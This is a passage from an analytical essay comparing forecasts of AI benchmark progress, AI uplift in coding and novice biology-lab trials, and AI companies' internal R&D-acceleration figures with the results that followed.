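Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

The panel's answers on time horizons fit the first explanation well. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. But they did not expect eight hours until 2030, which implies the next doubling would take between two and a half and three years. They seem to have expected growth to continue for a few months and then slow sharply. Some of the gap may come from wording, because the experts had to give a length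 for one question and a year for the other. The AI Impacts surveys show how much that difference can matter, but the effect would have to be very large to account for a fourfold slowdown.

The FrontierMath forecasts make the second explanation look weaker. The record rose from 2% in December 2024 to the 19% shown to the panel in mid-2025, or about 25 points a year. A straight line through those two points reaches about 53% at the end of 2026 and 75% before the end of 2027. Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which he says was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and the experts' median did not reach 75% until 2030. Extending the line would have made these forecasts more accurate, but the forecasters expected progress to slow, as they did with time horizons.

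The Hypermind forecasts of MATH scores roughly followed an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. Scores that run from 0% to 100% often follow such a curve, rising slowly at the bottom, fast in the middle and slowly again at the top, while the odds of solving a problem multiply by the same factor each year. The record's odds were about 1:13.5 in 2021, and the forecasts implied 1:7 in 2022 and even odds in 2025, so the odds doubled about once a year. The forecasters had the shape right, but Minerva then raised the record by almost four years of forecast progress in one step.

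Knowing about S-shaped curves can also lead forecasters to expect too much. On SWE-bench Verified, some AI Digest respondents noted that OpenAI's o3 had reached 72% and argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark is on the steep part of its curve. They forecast close to 90%. The highest score at the end of the year was 81%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so for the median forecast of 88% to be right, a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined.

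Epoch AI draws a further explanation from respondents' written reasons, which applies mainly to Cybench, a hacking test. Many expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny, but companies published them. This would fit with Cybench being the survey's worst benchmark forecast. It does not easily explain why the OSWorld forecast was also well below the result, since companies have no obvious reason to hide a model's ability to do tasks such as editing a slideshow. Epoch AI's other explanation for Cybench is that respondents called the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. Only a few dozen people gave reasons, too few to show how much each mistake contributed.

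Forecasters had reason to worry about unpublished results, since missing tests probably did hold down the official record on RE-Bench. Organisers could ask each forecaster for two numbers: the score the best model would achieve if tested, and the highest score anyone will publish. They could pay only for the second answer, but the difference would show how much each forecaster expected secrecy to lower the published record.

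None of this explains the revenue forecasts, where the mistake was to assume that growth would stay steady when it was speeding up. Many respondents did extend the trend, and wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it nearly quintupled. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have produced a forecast of only $19 billion.

The benchmark results suggest that forecast errors came more from expecting progress to slow than from bad arithmetic. A simple rule might have corrected this. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate, meaning that models get nearly everything right, within two years of release. FrontierMath came out in November 2024, so the rule would have predicted saturation by late 2026. Only 23% of the panel's experts had a median forecast of 90% or more even for 2030. The rule looks slightly more reliable than it is, because a benchmark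 that models make no progress on rarely becomes a leading one, but it would have been more accurate than most of the panel on FrontierMath.

### Why the AI Digest respondents came closer

Many of the AI Digest respondents had later results to work from. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 275 answered after o3, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and helped with the survey. The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% therefore came mostly from people who thought the record was already 24%.

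The leaderboard suggests that answering after o3 helped. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, answered before o3 and came 41st overall and eighth among the 138 early respondents. That means 5% of the early respondents (seven people) and 12% of the later ones (33 people) beat him. The later respondents may have been better forecasters anyway, but the extra information they had is the simpler explanation.

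They also expected faster progress. At the start of 2025, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, most of the LEAP panel expected less than Todd's 32% by the end of 2026. LEAP's starting figure of 19% was five points lower than OpenAI's own figure for o3. That gap accounts for some of the difference, but it cannot explain why the panel's forecast was lower for a date twelve months later.

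Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but scored about the same. This suggests that the group as a whole already expected about the right amount of progress, so higher forecasts brought no advantage. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

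The survey also looked only a year ahead, which makes forecasting easier. That can't be the whole reason it did better, because Hypermind's worst miss was on a question less than a year away. The difference is that none of the five benchmarks jumped in 2025 as much as MATH did with Minerva. Payment doesn't explain the result either, since the group with no reported payment did better than two groups paid for accuracy.

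The respondents' forecasts may have been accurate partly by luck, since they cover only one year and five related benchmarks. On the same FrontierMath question, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the latest estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%. That is also close to the result, but Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts as new scores come in, so it is weak evidence that the respondents judged well a year earlier.

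AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again in January 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reports that her January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March. She had been one of the most accurate respondents on the 2025 benchmarks, where she erred slightly in the other direction, towards optimism.

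## How forecasts of experiments with human users compared with results

In two trials from 2025, forecasts of how much AI would help people were far too high, whereas most of the benchmark forecasts were too low. METR ran one trial with experienced programmers, and the non-profit Active Site ran the other with novices in a biology laboratory.

### METR's trial of 16 programmers

METR recruited programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and reported their own times. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code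 editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A follow-up note, METR (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The 34 economics experts had predicted an average time saving of 39%, the 54 machine learning experts 38%, and the programmers themselves 24%. These averages don't rule out a few accurate forecasts, but if five of the machine learning experts had predicted the result exactly, the other 49 must have predicted an average saving of 44%.

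A forecast of no effect would have done much better than any of these averages. It would have earned about $49 of the possible $50 under METR's payment formula, compared with about $20 for the machine learning experts' average.

METR collected the experts' forecasts while the trial was still running, and told them it didn't know the result either. It explained open-source projects and AI coding tools, described how it had recruited the programmers, and listed each project's size and age. It also told the experts that 94% of the programmers had used chatbots in their work but only 25% had used Cursor (the final figure for Cursor was 44%). The printed briefing doesn't mention that the programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, although Becker and colleagues list this familiarity among the likely causes of the slowdown. Some experts may therefore have pictured programmers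 who knew their code less well.

The briefing also made a slowdown look unlikely. The experts knew that the programmers could ignore AI whenever it wasn't helpful, so they could reasonably have assumed that programmers would stop using it if it wasted their time. But the programmers didn't notice the slowdown. After the trial, they estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, only slightly less than they had predicted beforehand.

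Nobody in the trial did the same task both with and without AI, so the programmers couldn't check their impressions against a direct comparison. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed. The same mistake could affect the surveys in which AI companies ask their staff how much faster AI makes them.

The programmers' forecasts still correlated with their actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. On the other tasks, the less time they expected to save, the more it slowed them down. They could tell which tasks suited AI, but they overestimated how much it would help. DellaVigna and Vivalt found the same pattern in social science forecasts.

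### Objections to the trial

The slowdown itself is uncertain, partly because sixteen programmers is a small sample. METR calculated its confidence interval using tasks as the unit of analysis, and the interval is somewhat wider if the calculation also accounts for chance in which programmers took part. The lower end is a slowdown of only 2%, so the interval would not have to widen much to include no effect.

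It is much more certain that the forecasters were wrong. On the logarithmic scale METR used for its analysis, the experts' forecast of a 38% saving is about eight standard errors from the result, and a 24% saving is nearly six. Even if the standard error were twice as large, the experts' forecast would be four standard errors away. Chance could have made a small saving look like a slowdown, but it is very unlikely to have done so with a saving of 38%.

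The second objection is that the setting was unusual, and METR agrees that it was. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions, and the programmers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. This is a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to programmers in general, but a weaker defence of the forecasts, because METR had described the projects to the forecasters and asked them about this trial.

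Lack of practice with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The programmers who had used Cursor before, fewer than half of the group, slowed down about as much as the rest. The result also changed little when METR left out up to the first eight AI tasks each programmer did.

Only two programmers in the trial were known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours, too few to show whether expert users would have been faster with AI. The first appeared to work about 25% faster with it. After METR published the paper, the second said that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduced the group's estimated time saving from about 25% to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that people who relied heavily on AI may have declined to join because they would have had to do half their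 tasks without it.

METR's checks on the measurements are more reassuring. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% from the programmers' own reports. Labellers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. METR considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' overconfidence in AI and its unreliable output. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggested changes. But METR warns against relying on any one of these explanations, because the trial was too small to test so many.

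### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR published these figures in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable.

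The main problem was that more programmers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

METR can miss a large time saving if programmers hold back tasks. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. If AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest, it would save 15% overall. But if he withholds those three, METR will measure no saving. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true effect, though by a limited amount, because only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be missing.

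METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work without AI. Some participants found it hard to say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by itself) was running. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which METR forbade AI.

METR believes AI probably saved programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it cannot say how much. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it does not estimate AI's current effect. A large saving today would not make the experts right, because they were predicting the earlier trial. Their forecast may describe later tools well, but they could not have known that from the evidence METR gave them.

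The follow-up also shows why forecasters need to know how people will join a trial. Predicting the follow-up's published estimate would have required predicting how many programmers would refuse to work without AI. A forecaster who expected AI to become very useful should have expected more refusals, and so might have predicted a smaller measured effect. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks, which would stop programmers from withholding tasks.

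### The laboratory trial

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. AI systems had begun to do better than specialists on written biology tests, but nobody knew how much they would help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's attempt to measure this.

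The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instruction from the staff. The judges did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

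Only five people in the internet group did so (6.6%), and four in the AI group (5.2%). Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both percentages. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares these forecasts with the results and with the assumptions Active Site used to decide how many people it needed.

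| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.1 |
| **Result** | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The trial's organisers were more optimistic than the typical forecaster, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests.

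Luck could explain the forecast error for the internet group, but it is very unlikely to explain the error for the AI group. If the true success rate in the internet group were 12%, five or fewer of 76 novices would succeed about 9% of the time. If the true rate in the AI group were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280.

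However, the trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helps. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the forecasters' overall medians. For the difference between the groups, a standard approximation gives an interval from about −9 to +6 points, well below the 15 points that the forecasters expected. They were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI, but they may have been right about how many times more likely AI would make success.

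Other measurements in the trial point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that some participants finished earlier or needed fewer attempts. A forecaster who expected a small improvement may well have been right, even though the main result was slightly negative.

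### Superforecasters and specialists

The superforecasters predicted the completion rates most accurately, and the virologists, who knew the work best, predicted them least accurately. The virologists' largest error was overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual share, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

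The superforecasters better predicted how many novices would succeed, but which group better predicted uplift depends on how it is measured. The superforecasters' medians imply a gain of 8 percentage points and the virologists' a gain of 10, so the superforecasters were slightly closer to the observed change of −1.4 points. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double. The virologists were therefore closer to the observed ratio, and to Hong and colleagues' later estimate of 1.4 for a typical task. These comparisons are approximate because the two medians in a group can come from different people.

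Parry and colleagues are cautious about the ranking. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When they repeatedly drew random samples from the forecasters' answers, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

The scores for 12 questions about the trial are somewhat stronger evidence that virologists were less accurate. The 15 most accurate forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If the groups had been equally accurate, the chance of no virologist being in the top 15 would have been about 1.5%. But all 12 questions concerned the same trial, so a single shared mistake about how hard the tasks were could have lowered every virologist's score. The result doesn't show that virologists would also do worse on a different experiment.

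The superforecasters' advantage fits DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that people who forecast one social science study well tended to forecast others well, and that expertise in the field did not help. In the 2022 tournament, though, superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

Pay probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but nobody can check this because Parry and colleagues do not say how the forecasters were paid or whether their pay depended on accuracy. They scored the quantile forecasts with a formula that rewards accuracy, so the institute could have based payments on the scores. If only one group had an accuracy bonus, or if the groups received very different fees, some of the gap could reflect differences in effort.

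### How the result changed estimates of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

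This change was small for such a large error, but it may have been reasonable because the outbreak question included laboratory accidents, which mostly have nothing to do with novices using AI. A forecaster whose estimate depended mainly on accidents would have little reason to change it, even after being badly wrong about the trial.

The forecasters said they would raise their estimates if a repeat of the trial with newer models had a different result. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Because the forecasters gave these answers before the next trial, readers can check whether the same people raise their estimates as they said they would if AI does produce a fivefold improvement.

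The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk also moved closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that the evidence built agreement. But the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, and people often move towards a group's average even without new evidence. The organisers could have separated the two causes by showing the results to everyone and the other forecasts to only half of the panel.

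Forecasters' accuracy on the trial was a poor predictor of their estimates of outbreak risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters initially gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small compared with the spread across the panel, where a quarter of people said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

In the second survey, the forecasters also revised their predictions about future trials. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it repeated the trial in 2030. They had expected 27% with mid-2025 models, so this is a large correction to base on four successes among 77 people. With numbers that small, the true success rate in 2025 could have been anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The new forecasts may be too low, especially since forecasters have often underestimated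 how quickly AI improves on benchmarks.

### Why uplift forecasts were too high and benchmark forecasts too low

A person can underestimate how quickly models will improve on tests and still overestimate how much a high-scoring model will help its users. Most benchmark forecasts were about future models, whereas METR's and Active Site's forecasters predicted the effect of existing ones, so they needed to understand how people use AI much more than how quickly it was improving.

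High test scores may have made the forecasts of human performance worse. A senior author of the Active Site study, writing for METR, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A forecaster who knew this could easily have expected the model to help a novice in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also reports that, on biology tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Active Site's forecasters expected about half that ratio in the laboratory, so if they were reasoning from results like this, they adjusted downwards, but not by enough.

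Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between tests and laboratory work. The first is that experts usually write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The second is that participants may not have used the models well, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. However, people who used AI more did no better on the cell culture task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

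A trial that counts only people who finish everything can also miss help with individual steps. The AI group got further than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but hardly anyone in either group completed all three core tasks. If success on each task were independent, and AI raised success on cell culture from 55% to 69% but did nothing for the other two tasks, the share completing all three would rise only from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77. Forecasters who correctly expected AI to help with many steps could still have greatly overestimated the final result.

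Similarly, in METR's trial, AI produced code quickly, but the programmers then had to check it, correct it or throw it away. A benchmark that scores code only by automatic tests leaves out much of this work. METR has preliminary evidence that AI working alone could often write the main part of the code for such tasks, but usually left out required documentation or tests.

Researchers also summarise the two kinds of results differently, which adds to the contrast. One very good system can raise a benchmark record, but a trial's result is an average over all participants, including those who used AI badly or hardly at all. If a few programmers learned to work twice as fast and the rest slowed down, the record for speed would rise sharply, but the average might not improve.

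The simplest explanation for the high uplift forecasts is that forecasters tend to overestimate experimental effects whether or not AI is involved, as they did in DellaVigna and Vivalt's social science projects. People tend to test treatments that they have some reason to think will work, and forecasters may give too much weight to those reasons. This doesn't explain why the benchmark forecasts were too low. The best explanation for that is still that forecasters expected progress to slow down.

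### Whether two trials show a pattern

Two trials are too few to show that people generally overestimate uplift from AI. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the forecasts for both trials would be too high a quarter of the time. Having 88 experts forecast METR's trial and 77 forecasters predict Active Site's doesn't change this much, because everyone in a survey was predicting the same trial and could have made the same mistake. The record of forecasts in social science makes overestimation more plausible, but few of those studies were about AI.

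The two trials are well known partly because their results were surprising. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier trials of AI coding tools, both on artificial tasks, that found speedups of 56% and 21%. The experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% are about midway between them. The experts might have done well at forecasting another trial of that kind, but they may have wrongly assumed that the earlier results would carry over to experienced programmers working on their own projects.

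Unpublished trials make it harder to tell how unusual these two were. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, nine were public, four were under review and three were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial secrecy. If surprising results are more likely to be published, or if companies withhold the most worrying ones, published trials will give a misleading picture of forecasters' accuracy.

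The interviewees also said that uplift trials are hard to compare with one another. AI systems change, people get better at using them, and more of the comparison group already relies on AI elsewhere. Active Site's participants got access to two new models in the last weeks of the trial. The forecasting error in one trial may therefore be a poor guide to the error in the next, even when the tasks are the same.

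*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews controlled experiments on coding assistants, AI systems that write doctors' notes, and AI systems that support medical decisions. Researchers running future trials like these could collect forecasts from the same panel before seeing the results, and include a forecast of no effect as a baseline.

A planned series of trials would be better still, because nobody could choose the cases after seeing which forecasts had failed. The Active Site author writing for METR proposes testing AI in laboratory trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so a forecast survey would add little to the cost. After ten trials, organisers could check whether forecasts were usually too high, whether superforecasters remained closest, and whether the forecasters had overcorrected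 after the first result. They would need to commit to publishing at least the completion rate from every trial, including any that suggested AI had made dangerous work much easier.

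## Forecasting what AI companies' internal evaluations show

A scored survey could show whether outsiders can predict the results of AI companies' internal evaluations, and whether seeing those results helps people forecast later events, such as security incidents. People learn nothing from seeing a score they could already predict exactly, and even a score that surprises everyone may have no bearing on later events.

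None of the scored surveys described so far checked its forecasts against a company's internal evaluations. The nearest evidence comes from a study of conditional forecasts, an outside review of one company's data, and figures companies publish about themselves.

### How much a result can improve a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a company will disclose a security incident involving its new model within a year. Her expected Brier score is 0.25. The company then shows her an internal test result, which is equally likely to move her forecast to 80% or to 20%. If her forecasts are calibrated, her expected score falls to 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) whichever way the result goes.

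The improvement of 0.09 is the variance of her new forecast. Call her present forecast p and her new one P. On average P must equal p, since otherwise she should change her forecast before seeing anything. Her expected score after seeing the result is therefore

average of P(1 − P) = p − average of P² = p(1 − p) − variance of P.

In the example, the new forecast is always 0.3 away from its average, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09. A result that moved her only to 60% or 40% would improve her expected score by 0.01, a ninth as much.

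Seeing a result can also make forecasts worse. If the test had nothing to do with security incidents, the chance of one would still be 50%, and moving to 80% or 20% would worsen her expected score to 0.34. She would do as well as if she had stayed at 50% if the events she rates at 80% happen 65% of the time and those she rates at 20% happen 35% of the time. High scores on biology tests may have misled the forecasters of Active Site's laboratory trial.

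Measuring the benefit takes many questions. The forecaster who sees the results loses 0.04 when an event goes the way she expected and 0.64 when it doesn't, so a fifth of the time she does worse than someone who stayed at 50%. Her average advantage reaches two standard errors after about 28 independent questions. If the results moved her only to 60% or 40%, that would take about 380.

### The biorisk forecasts of 2025

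In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how AI test results would change their estimates. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%. When the experts assumed that AI matched the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount.

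AI companies run this test on their own models, so a company could be the first to know that the assumption has come true. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten most individual virologists on such questions, but that doesn't show it could match a top team. People could disagree about whether a model has done so unless organisers specify the team's score and how the model must take the test.

A forecaster's two estimates also limit the probability she can give the test result. If she puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the team, she can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching it, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If 0.3% is instead her estimate of the risk without that capability, her overall estimate must be higher. This limit doesn't have to hold for the group medians, which may come from different people, but organisers can check each person's answers against it.

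Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI matched the team. Her risk estimate if it did not must then be about 0.17%. Learning the result would improve her expected Brier score from 0.002991 to 0.002975, or about half a percent, even though a match would multiply her risk estimate by five. Her expected logarithmic score would improve by about 7.5%. Under either rule, organisers would have to wait centuries for enough epidemics to measure the benefit.

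They need later events that are more common but still related to the risk. For example, they could show forecasters a model's virology score and ask them to predict the result of the next laboratory trial with novices. The people who forecast Active Site's trial changed their estimates of outbreak risk after seeing its results, but Parry and colleagues could not yet score the change because the estimates were for 2028.

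Organisers can also use conditional forecasts to decide, with little effort, which internal results are worth requesting. Outsiders can state how likely each result is and what they would believe after seeing it, and the organisers can then use the formula above to calculate the expected improvement. A company would not have to disclose anything at this stage.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on how it trained them, its own forecasts of a future model's results, and about 15 staff interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its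 models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Some outsiders had expected much less. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This suggests that people familiar with AI can underestimate what is happening inside a company, just as most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores.

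This comparison is weak evidence, because nobody had agreed on a question or a scoring rule in advance. The top of Greenblatt's range is also the bottom of METR's. METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if Greenblatt was forecasting AI's contribution alone, the comparable figure is closer to 1.8 than 2.

Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, adapted from one by Epoch AI. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, the company reported that the index was rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR included newer, unreleased models and got 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who had repeated Anthropic's figure would have missed by 0.2, which is small compared with the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the unreleased models also made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a one-time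 jump, which may have been more useful than the revised figure.

The choice of analysis affected the estimate more than the extra models did. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A forecast of 1.3 would be 0.6 too low under METR's main analysis and 0.2 too high under the lowest alternative.

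### Questions about companies' own measurements

Companies have begun to publish regular figures on how much research their AI systems do, which would make good forecasting questions. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

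Different ways of extending the trend give very different results. A straight line through the two figures reaches just over 51% in February 2027. If the odds rise by the same factor as before, which was at least 35, the share reaches at least 92%. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. Because these baselines are so far apart, even a fairly rough forecast could be informative.

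The rating method is a bigger difficulty. If Anthropic switches to a rating model that credits Claude with more of the work, the share will rise without any change in the research. The low February figure is somewhat reassuring, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work led by people would have reported about 10% that month even if Claude had led nothing. But this rules out such errors only for the work Anthropic was doing in February. To check later figures, an outside reviewer could have the August rater and human judges grade the same random sample of work.

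OpenAI measures how well its agents do on real research tasks. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. Forecasters could predict that share for a later month if OpenAI defined an intervention in advance. The definition should probably distinguish correcting a typing mistake from rescuing a failed experiment.

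Such figures also depend on which tasks people give the agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's data on real work are better evidence than benchmarks. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Real work includes difficulties that benchmarks leave out, but staff may give harder tasks to better agents, which would hold the figure down even as the agents improved. OpenAI could separate changes in the tasks from changes in the agents by also running its newest agents on June's tasks.

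| Quantity to forecast | Published figure | What the question should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | The rating model, its instructions and how reviewers sample the work |
| Share of OpenAI's successful four- to eight-hour agent tasks that needed human intervention | Over half, reported in September 2026 | The set of tasks and the definition of intervention |
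| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 times, as METR estimated for October 2026 | The models included, the comparison period and the statistical analysis |

### Surveys of a company's own staff

Companies also ask employees how much AI helps them. Anthropic used one such survey in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

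METR could criticise the framing because it had seen the questions, which were not available to readers of the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists them among the unpublished material that Anthropic supplied, along with details of how the company followed up with participants.

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

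The speedup employees report from AI can be much larger than the company's overall speedup. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and doesn't help with the rest, such as waiting for training runs. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50, so the company works about twice as fast. If AI had made people only six times as fast at the same 55%, the work would have taken about 54 hours. Doubling the employees' reported gain would therefore make the company only 9% faster.

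So the employees' 12 and METR's 2 could both be right. The employees could also be badly wrong, like the programmers in METR's trial who thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A survey organiser should therefore not use staff opinion to settle a question about how fast a company is progressing. Outsiders could forecast the poll's average, but an accurate forecast would show only that they understood what the employees believed.

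### What companies publish and what they leave out

Some published company figures agree with independent tests. Epoch AI compared reported scores for eight leading models with its own tests on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found no statistically significant differences. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a company's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%.

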